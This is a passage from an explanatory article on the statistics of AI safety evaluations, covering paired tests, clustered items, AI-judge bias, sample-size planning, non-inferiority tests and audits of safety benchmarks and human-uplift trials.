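The bootstrap fails in one of the lopsided cases, where one model passes and the other fails on 8% of items, and the reverse never happens. A test of 15 items then has a 29% chance of containing no discordant pair, in which case every bootstrap resample shows a gap of exactly zero. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap did better when he drew small samples from real benchmark results, with 83% coverage at 15 items and 95.5% at 100. His advice still suits safety tests, which tend to resemble the lopsided cases because failures are rare.

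The two studies disagree about the Bayesian interval partly because they tested it differently. Bowyer and colleagues mostly drew the true success rates from the distribution their method assumes, and a correctly computed Bayesian interval then has the right average coverage at any sample size. They also tried fixed rates and mismatched assumptions, and the method mostly held up, but they did not compare it with the Bonett–Price interval. Arawjo tested fixed settings and gave weight to the worst one. With 300 simulations each, though, chance could largely explain the small difference between worst-case coverage of 89.0% and 91.7%.

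A stronger objection is that the Bayesian method gets worse as the evaluation grows, beyond about 125 items according to Arawjo. In his simulations, a Bayesian test for paired pass/fail results had a false-positive rate of 9.4% at 100 items, compared with 3.2% for mid-p. The problem is probably the computation, not Bayesian reasoning. The published code draws 10,000 random combinations of success rates and correlation and weights each by how well it fits the data. With more data, fewer combinations fit, so the interval depends on only a few of them. Drawing more combinations or using a better search would help.

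For pass/fail results on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for one model's rate, the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference, and McNemar's mid-p test for a p-value. His open-source package evalstats applies them by default. The Bonett–Price interval needs no random numbers and little arithmetic. It adds 1 to each discordant count and 2 to the number of items, then applies the usual formula. For A and B, the adjusted gap is (15 − 6) ÷ 122, or 7.4 points, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 14.6 points. The interval only just excludes zero, consistent with the mid-p value of 0.041, so B could be anywhere from barely safer to much safer than A.

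The separate Wilson intervals are 12% to 26% for A and 6% to 18% for B. Their overlap is a poor guide to whether A and B differ because it ignores the pairing.

### Related items

All these methods assume that the items are independent. Suppose 10 of the 14 requests that only A failed were rewordings of a single trick. The test would then count one weakness ten times. Counting it once would change the split from 14–5 to 5–5.

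Test writers often produce items in such families, or *clusters*, like several questions about one passage, one question in many languages, or one template with different details. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template, by repeatedly drawing 100 problems and scoring a small language model on them. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, so their coverage dropped from 99% to 51%.

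Under a standard approximation from survey research, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. When two models are compared, ρ is the correlation between their score differences on related items, so rewordings that both models handle alike do not inflate the variance.

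Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate this correlation from the results. For every two items in a cluster, the evaluator multiplies their deviations from the average and adds the products to the variance. If related items tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

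The correction needs many clusters, which a small evaluation may not have. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals still contained the true value less often than they should on small samples. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, and with 10 templates its intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the same approach had 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ.

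Qiu takes ρ from earlier evaluations on similar items and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the formula above. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary average scores. The method assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, but on SWE-bench ρ varied about tenfold between systems. It is safer to write requests from many unrelated sources.

Some groupings of items need no correction. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of the benchmark MMLU-Pro as clusters, 6 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small to detect reliably by his standard, up from 4. That correction is right if the claim extends to subjects that the benchmark leaves out, but unnecessary if every version of the test will contain the same subjects in the same proportions. Qiu showed the difference on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, where ordinary intervals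 contained the true value 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when he held it fixed.

### Several runs per item

Repeated runs of the same request are the most closely related items. Suppose A and B always answer a given request the same way, and the evaluator runs every request ten times and pools the answers. The split becomes 140–50, and the p-value falls from 0.039 to less than one in ten billion, although the repeats add no new information.

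The evaluator should instead average each model's runs on each request, subtract one model's average from the other's, and analyze the 120 differences. These are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The evaluator can use a paired t-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for fractional scores but has not yet published tests of his methods on repeated runs.

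*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), fits one Bayesian model to all the runs instead of averaging them, with runs nested in items and items nested in subject areas. AISI argues that tests on averaged data ignore this structure and can mislead when areas have unequal numbers of items. But in AISI's own comparison of two models, the framework found differences similar to those from t-tests. Averaging is usually enough when comparing two conditions with the same number of runs on every item.

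Extra runs help a paired comparison more than a single score. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, they could remove at most two thirds of a single score's variance. If two such models have success rates with a correlation of 0.5 across items, pairing cancels half of the variance between items and none of the variance between runs, so the runs account for four fifths of what is left. Ten runs of 120 items would then be as precise as one run of about 430 items, but would require 1,200 answers per model. However many times the same 120 items were run, the comparison could not be more precise than one run of about 600 items.

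Miller advises against reducing run-to-run variation by turning down to zero the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. The variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one run per item at the normal setting. All of the variance is then between items, which extra runs cannot reduce, and the evaluator is testing a different condition from the one people will use. When an answer is a single word or letter, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the right answer as the score, which removes the run-to-run variation without changing the model.

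### Errors by an AI judge

Evaluators often use another language model, an *AI judge*, to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. If the judge makes mistakes equally often for A and B, real differences are harder to detect, but equally safe models still get equal scores on average. If its mistakes mostly affect one model, it can create a difference that isn't real. Suppose both models actually fail on 10% of requests, but A explains its refusals at length, and the judge mistakes 8% of those refusals for compliance. A's measured failure rate rises to 17.2% while B's stays at 10%. This false gap of 7.2 points is nearly as large as the gap in the running example, and adding items makes it more statistically significant.

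The usual safeguard is to check that the judge agrees with human graders on a sample. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, a kappa above 0.8 is often called "almost perfect". Arawjo simulated biased judges and applied ordinary tests to their scores. For pass/fail grades, the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random error leaves less noise to hide its bias. Agreement figures also pool both models' answers, so they do not show whether the errors favour one model.

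Human labels can do more than vouch for the judge. In *prediction-powered inference*, the evaluator uses them to estimate its bias and subtract it:

corrected gap = judge's gap on all items + (human gap − judge's gap) on the labelled items

Suppose the judge finds a gap of 7.5 points on all 120 requests. People then grade both models' answers to 40 of them, chosen at random. On those 40, the judge's gap is 10 points and the human gap is 5, so we subtract the 5-point difference from 7.5 to get a corrected gap of 2.5 points. This correction doesn't require knowing why the judge errs. The interval has to include the uncertainty from having only 40 labelled requests. Refined versions of the method give the judge less weight when it predicts the human grades poorly.

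Arawjo illustrates this with constructed data in which new instructions improved an assistant's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 and shortened it. The judge gave long answers higher scores, a bias that can hide a real difference or create a false one if it isn't corrected. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed no difference (−0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98), although their agreement with human scores was 0.83. Correcting them with 15 labelled items per version gave an estimate of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

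For the correction to work, the labelled items must be a random sample, with both models' answers graded for each, and nobody may have used them to tune the judge. Having people check only the 19 discordant pairs would save effort, but it would miss every error that hid a disagreement. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items and treats 15 as the minimum. He also found that the method helps only if the judge is reasonably good. If the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is 0.4, the labels are as informative as about 1.5 times as many would be without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. With 120 requests and two models there are only 240 answers, so it may be simplest for people to grade them all, without knowing which model wrote which.

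## Deciding how many items are needed

After 120 requests, the evaluator still could not tell whether B was barely safer than A or much safer. The evaluator could have predicted this before sending any requests, because the precision of a paired comparison depends on the number of items and on how often the two models disagree.

### The smallest difference worth detecting

A power calculation starts from the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose B costs more to run than A, and the developer would switch only if B's failure rate were at least 7.5 percentage points lower. The conventional target is 80% power to detect a real gap of that size, with a 5% false-positive rate.

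If δ is the real gap and d is the *discordance rate*, the share of items that produce discordant pairs, the number of items needed is about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

Each item adds +1, −1 or 0 to the tally. If the models are equally safe, the variance per item is d, so the observed gap must exceed 1.96√(d ÷ n) to be significant. If the real gap is δ, the variance is d − δ², and 80% of results exceed the threshold when δ is 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving for n gives the formula. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) uses a simpler version, n = 7.85 × d ÷ δ², which slightly overstates the number of items needed.

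At the discordance rate of A and B (19 in 120, or 15.8%), detecting a gap of 7.5 points takes 219 requests, about 35 of which would be discordant. Without pairing, each model would need 347 requests of its own. The 120 requests in the example would detect a real 7.5-point gap only about 54% of the time.

| Real gap | 10% discordant | 15.8% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 77 | 122 | 194 |
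| 7.5 points | 138 | 219 | 347 |
| 5 points | 312 | 495 | 783 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,379 | 2,178 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The choice of test matters less. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p test needs at most three more pairs than the normal approximation, while the exact and continuity-corrected tests need considerably more. For a gap of 7.5 points, the continuity correction raises the number of items needed from 219 to about 245.

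On very small test sets, counting outcomes directly is better than relying on a normal approximation. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) does this when comparing language-model agents on 60 tasks per benchmark. An exact test needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to reach significance, so the smallest improvement that can be significant on 60 tasks is 10 points. A change that truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would produce at least six such pairs only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks. The paper calls 10 points the minimum detectable effect, but the smallest gap that can be significant is always smaller than the gap a test will reliably detect, and here the test would miss a true 10-point improvement 44% of the time.

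### Guessing the discordance rate

The evaluator has to supply d before the test. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for paired medical tests that can be used to narrow d down from rough failure rates. If A fails 18.3% of requests and B fails 10.8%, the discordance rate is at least 7.5%, its value if B fails only where A does. It is 25.2% if their failures are unrelated, and higher only if each model tends to fail where the other succeeds. As the rate rises from 7.5% to 25.2%, the number of requests needed rises from 103 to 350.

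Closely related models disagree less. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) puts the disagreement rate at around 10% between original models and versions that developers have modified to run more efficiently. Two separately trained models may disagree far more often. The detectable difference therefore depends on what is being compared as well as the test set. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a gain of 3.0 points from one technique was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed fewer answers.

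A wrong guess about the discordance rate can change whether a difference appears reliably detectable. Zhuang and colleagues compared models before and after *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less precision. One model lost 3.2 points on 500 items. The smallest reliably detectable change was 4.0 points if 10% of items were discordant (only one version answered correctly) and 2.8 points if 5% were. The researchers had not kept the item-by-item results, so they could not tell which rate applied. They advise evaluators to commit to a discordance rate in advance, then publish the discordant counts so that readers can check it.

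A pilot run helps, but small pilots are noisy. If 5 of 30 pilot requests are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for the discordance rate is 7% to 34%, and the number of requests needed to detect a 7.5-point gap could be from about 100 to 470. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends adding a margin to whatever the pilot suggests. The pilot should supply only the discordance rate, and the target difference should come from the decision at stake, because the gap observed in 30 requests is mostly noise.

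Evaluators can also calculate how many results they need when they should be calculating how many tasks. A pilot for *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models editing code, suggested that one measure needed 55 pairs of results per model. The full study ran 36 tasks 13 times each, but runs of the same task were so similar that 13 of them gave only as much information as one to about five independent runs. As the paper acknowledges, its statistical power depended on the 36 tasks, and nobody had calculated how many tasks it needed.

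The evaluator can safely correct the guess partway through by having software report only the total number of discordant pairs, without showing which model is ahead, and extending the run if the total is unexpected. Equally safe models would still split those pairs like fair coin tosses, so the extension does not raise the exact test's false-positive rate. The decision to extend must depend only on the total and follow a rule the evaluator wrote beforehand.

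Running each question more than once also reduces the smallest detectable difference. For 198 questions and two models whose success rates have a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that going from one run per question to ten reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Correcting the variance for pairing changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8. He also suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on detecting a 3-point difference when scores have no run-to-run randomness. With one pass/fail answer per question, detecting that difference between the same models would require about 3,600 questions.

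Another way to reduce the number of items is to drop those on which the models are likely to agree. Kübler and colleagues cut a large benchmark almost in half this way while keeping most of the items whose results changed. This works well for checking whether quantization damaged a model, but less well for supporting a safety claim, because the remaining requests no longer represent the original class and the gap in failure rates will be larger on them than on all requests.

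Power calculators can also mislead. Many report the number of items per condition for an unpaired test, which users may then multiply by 1 minus the correlation between the models. Kotawala shows that with several standard tools this gives half the right answer, such as 515 items instead of 1,028 for success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. The shortcut corrects the variance of only one model's score, but the variance of the difference between two scores includes both.

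### Power calculated after the result

The figure of 219 requests comes from the observed gap and discordance rate between A and B. This is fine for illustrating the arithmetic, but using the figure to judge the finished test would be a mistake. An evaluator who said "we had 120 of the 219 requests we needed, so the test was underpowered" would only be restating the p-value.

Power calculated from the observed gap assumes that the real gap is the same size. Under that assumption, a comparison that gives p = 0.05 would reach significance at the 0.05 level in only half of all repetitions, so its "observed power" is 50% whatever the number of items. Lower p-values always give higher observed power. Kotawala reports the ratio of actual to required items for leaderboard comparisons, and acknowledges that for a single pair this ratio adds no information to the p-value. A barely significant result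 always has about half the items that this calculation requires.

Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, gives two medical results with the same p-value (0.71) and observed power (7%). Both are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. One has a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91, which is consistent with anything from less than half the event rate to almost double it. The other has an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which rules out any difference large enough to matter. This contrast is visible in the intervals but not in the observed power.

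### Showing that a new version is no less safe

Suppose the developer compresses B into a cheaper version, C, and tests both on 120 new harmful requests. Both models fail 10, B alone fails 3 and C alone fails 5. C's failure rate is 1.7 points higher, with p = 0.73 on the exact test. This does not show that compression left safety unchanged, because the 95% Bonett–Price interval runs from C being 3.4 points better to C being 6.7 points worse. If C were 6.7 points worse, it would have lost most of what B seemed to gain over A.

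Medical researchers make the same mistake. Schmidt cites a trial of a blood thinner whose investigators concluded that there was "no increase in intracranial or fatal bleeding" in one group of patients. The interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.40 to 1.87, so the data were compatible with an 87% increase.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable worsening, for example 3 points. The null hypothesis is then that C is worse than B by 3 points or more. The evaluator can reject it at the 5% level only if the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval for the worsening is below 3 points. Here it is 5.9 points, so the evaluator cannot declare C non-inferior. The 5% now limits how often the evaluator approves a version that is at least 3 points worse, which is the error that matters when deciding whether C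 is safe enough.

If the two models are really equally safe, 80% power requires about 6.18 × d ÷ (margin)² items, where d is the proportion of discordant pairs. With 8 discordant pairs in 120 requests, a margin of 3 points requires 458 requests. If C is really one point worse, the true difference is only 2 points from the margin, and the test needs about 1,030 requests.

The evaluator has to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine it. Schmidt describes one approach, which is to start from earlier evidence of a benefit and decide how much of that benefit to preserve. A margin of 3 points would preserve 60% of the estimated 7.5-point gain from A to B. But the interval for that gain starts at 0.1 points, so a cautious evaluator could not be sure that the true gain was as large as 3 points. Margins also add up over successive releases. If each of five releases may be 3 points worse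 than the one before, the fifth could be 15 points worse than the starting version, even though every release passed its test. Comparing each release with the same fixed version avoids this.

A version can be significantly worse and still non-inferior. If C's failure rate were higher by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, the evaluator could be confident that compression did some harm and that the harm was within the margin. Whether to accept that harm depends on how well the developer justified the margin.

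An *equivalence test* combines two tests, which rule out C being worse or better by more than the margin. It suits a claim that compression left a model's behaviour unchanged. A safety claim still holds if C is better, so a non-inferiority test is usually enough.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) uses disagreement rates between compressed models and their originals to calculate how many items such claims need. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test with a typical disagreement rate of 14%, his figures are 962 items for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. GPQA is much harder than MMLU but needs only 749 items for a 2-point margin, because compression changes fewer of the answers.

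Singh's item counts are too low for the equivalence test he proposes. His formula gives 80% power for a single one-sided test, but showing equivalence requires passing two. With his item counts, two equally good models would pass both only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items, or roughly 1,330, 3,000 and 12,000 for the three margins on MMLU.

### When a model never fails

A test sometimes ends without a single failure. If a model fails a proportion p of requests, and the requests are independent, the probability that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

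(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero failures in 100 requests therefore still leaves an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the approximation, known as the *rule of three*, to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations.

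The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate shows no failures on a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this chance for safety test sets of various sizes, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean run of 100 | Clean run of 520 | Clean run of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
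| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 81% |

A run of 520 items with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Either rate could be far too high for a catastrophic kind of misuse.

These figures assume independent prompts. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten similar ones, even a correlation of 0.1 within families means they provide only as much information as about 270 independent prompts, which roughly doubles the upper bound. Likewise, running 100 prompts ten times each without a failure does not lower the bound for new prompts to 0.3%.

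Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, plan small medical studies by solving the formula for the sample size. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs at least 299 requests with no failures. A model is likely to pass this test only if its failure rate is well below 1%. A model that fails one request in 200 meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, it would have to fail less than about once in 1,340 requests. An evaluator who expects an occasional failure should plan a longer test that allows for some, or a sequential test designed to show that a capability is absent.

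### Bounding one model and comparing two

A run with no failures puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but it does not show that the model is safer than another. Suppose B passes all 100 requests and A fails 4. The discordant pairs split 4–0, and the exact p-value is 0.125. B's failure rate is probably below 3%, but the evaluator cannot say with much confidence that it is lower than A's.

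Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, discuss a medical case in which none of 167 patients had a reaction, against an established rate of 15 in 10,000. At the established rate, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time, so the result is little evidence of an improvement.

Comparing rare failure rates takes far more items than bounding one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% for model A to 0.5% for model B with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model in an unpaired, one-sided test, or 4,670 in an unpaired, two-sided test. Few public test sets for safety are that large. Pairing could reduce the 4,670 to about 1,600 at best, if B failed only on prompts that A also failed. The comparison needs so many prompts because it depends on the few that either model fails. At these rates, 520 prompts would produce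 about five failures by A and two or three by B.

A developer can have good evidence that a new model's failure rate is below 1% but no useful evidence about whether it is safer than the old one. If the decision depends only on an absolute limit, the evidence about the new model's failure rate may be enough.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Low power hides real differences and inflates the ones that reach significance, even when the evaluator tests only once, at the planned end. With 120 requests and 15.8% discordance, the observed gap must be at least 7.1 points to be significant. If the real gap is 3 points, every significant result in B's favour will show a gap more than twice as large as the real one.

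The table assumes the same discordance rate throughout and uses the normal approximation. The last column averages over significant results in the right direction.

| Real gap | Requests | Chance of a significant result | Average gap when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 120 | 13% | 8.9 points |
| 3 points | 1,379 | 80% | 3.4 points |
| 7.5 points | 120 | 54% | 10.1 points |
| 7.5 points | 219 | 80% | 8.4 points |

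At 80% power, significant results overstate the true difference between the models by about 12% on average. At 13% power, the average significant result is three times the true difference, and about one significant result in fifty favours the wrong model. The bias comes from selecting the significant results, whether the evaluator reports only those or a reader remembers only those. The average over all results, significant or not, would be right.

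A large gap found in a small test may therefore be an overestimate, which makes it a poor basis for planning the next test. An evaluator who believed the 8.9-point gap would calculate that 154 requests were enough to confirm it. If the real gap were 3 points, a test of that size would have only a 15% chance of detecting it.

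## How often safety claims rest on comparisons that are too small

Nobody has yet used a representative sample of published AI safety claims to estimate how many rest on comparisons that were too small. Existing audits each cover only part of the question, and they cover different faults. An evaluator may use too few items to detect a difference that matters, publish a result without the details needed to judge its precision, or stop testing because of the results without saying so. Each fault can occur without the others. For example, a fully reported test may be nearly useless because it has only 50 items, and a test with 10,000 items may be quite precise even if it is published without error bars.

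Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that several test sets in GLUE, then a standard benchmark, were too small for most comparisons with the best models of the time. A typical machine-translation test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality. Safety failures are rarer than the differences between models on these tests, which measured ability.

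### Eight safety test suites

Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight evaluation suites that people use to support safety claims. In each simulated comparison, one model failed on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, and Kaur counted how often a test at the 5% significance level detected the difference in 8,000 repetitions. None of the eight suites reached 80% power. The figures for four of them follow.

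| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

All eight are well short of the 3,679 prompts per model that a one-sided test needs for 80% power. The lowest and highest figures in the table are for XSTest and SafetyBench, neither of which measures compliance with harmful requests. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. For the two suites of harmful requests, power was around 20%.

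These percentages depend heavily on the assumed failure rate. Kaur assumed 1% for every suite, based on the few published estimates, so only the number of prompts varies between suites in the calculation. If the first model fails on 8% of prompts instead, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate. The same suite can therefore be large enough for a common kind of failure but far too small for a rare one.

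Kaur also treated the two models' results as independent, although both are usually tested on the same prompts. Comparing their results prompt by prompt could at best reduce the number of prompts needed to about 1,230, if the safer model failed only where the other did, but would barely reduce it if their failures were unrelated.

Even in the best case, AdvBench would be too small. Its 520 prompts would yield 2.6 discordant pairs on average. A one-sided exact test needs at least five, all in the same direction, to reach significance, which would happen only about 12% of the time. The mid-p test needs four, which would happen about 26% of the time.

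The audit describes how well the suites could detect a halved failure rate. Kaur did not count how many developers have used one of these suites to claim that a failure rate had halved, so "15% to 59%" does not measure the share of safety claims that are unsound.

### A comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used safety test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that many papers use only part of a set. It cites papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers chose them.

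They then re-analyzed a published 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues of OpenAI's o1 with several other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guan and colleagues had concluded that o1 was better both at resisting harmful requests and at not refusing harmless ones. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is one of the few that outsiders have publicly examined in detail.

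On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, o1 gave a safe response to 274 and Sonnet to 247 (p = 0.004). On XSTest, o1 correctly answered 232 of the 250 harmless prompts and Sonnet 222 (p = 0.12). The claim is true only if both differences are real, and the XSTest difference was not significant at the 5% level, so these two public datasets could not establish it.

The re-analysis by Beyer and colleagues also has weaknesses. They estimated the counts by measuring pixels in a chart, and they used unpaired tests even though both models had faced the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Sonnet 28. The difference would be significant under McNemar's mid-p test if both models wrongly refused at least 11 of the same prompts, but the overlap can't be determined from the totals alone.

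The StrongREJECT result was less secure than its p-value implied because it relied on an automated judge, which gave o1 87.5% and Sonnet 78.9%. When people graded the same answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that is not statistically significant with 313 prompts (p = 0.38). If the human grades are right, the judge scored Sonnet about 11 points too low and o1 less than 5 points too low.

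Even so, Beyer and colleagues call the original findings sound, because Guan and colleagues had also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Someone auditing only the public results would have wrongly listed the claim as unsupported.

Differences in how researchers implement a test can also make comparisons unreliable. In another experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with several reasonable versions of the code. The attack succeeded on between 71% and 85% of 100 prompts, depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation. Some of that spread is probably chance, given only 100 prompts, but adding more prompts would not remove the rest.

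### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

Some safety claims are about one model rather than a comparison of two. A developer may report that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a particular cyberattack, because it failed all or nearly all of its attempts in a test. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), a workshop paper, treats this as a test of whether the model's success rate is below a stated threshold. It finds that "several" widely cited evaluations are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

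We can't calculate a rate from "several," and the authors picked evaluations that were already well known. Whether a test is large enough also depends on the threshold. By the rule of three, 100 failed attempts would meet a threshold of 5% but not one of 1%. Policies rarely state the threshold, so auditors have to infer it, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same test.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

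Other safety claims concern what people can do with a model's help. *Human-uplift trials* measure this by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The researchers could not pair the results by testing each person under both conditions, because participants would no longer be novices the second time. A trial of this kind therefore needs many more participants than a paired comparison would.

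The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates at which about 75 people per group would give 90% power. They also collected forecasts from subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. The assumed rates and the forecasts were both far too high.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
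| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial would have produced about 45 completions at the success rates assumed in planning. It produced nine, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it could have more than doubled it.

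Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Because these figures use chosen effect sizes instead of the observed one, they do more than restate the p-value, unlike "observed power".

With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, to reach significance on the trial's one-sided test. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people per group.

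The trial was still informative about large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, access to language models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The same effect in the laboratory would have raised completions from 6.6% to about 23%. That is close to the gain of 15 percentage points that a co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), gives as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. The trial would have detected an effect of this size roughly four times in five. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise concludes that a large effect is unlikely and that estimating the size precisely would need a larger sample.

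Outcomes that more people achieved hinted at a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (p = 0.025), but that analysis drops people after randomisation and covers only one of several tasks. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is more useful for planning another trial than for settling whether AI helps.

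Another trial would be slow and expensive. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Participants in the AI group got newer models as they came out, but the result still describes conditions in 2025.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the cloning task, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments and four more used the wrong assembly method. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A larger trial in 2025 would have measured the effect of the older models more precisely, but it would have been little more informative about current ones.

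A finer measure of performance can partly make up for a small number of participants. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to speed up a program with help from a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Everyone who makes some progress adds information to a comparison of running times, whereas in the biology trial 144 of 153 people had the same result on the main outcome.

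### An audit that mostly cleared the claims

Singh audited a different kind of claim, that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. He found 17 such claims in research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. Of these, 16 met his rules for inclusion, and 11 came with enough information to assess. For each of the 11, he calculated how many items an evaluation would need to show equivalence within 2 percentage points.

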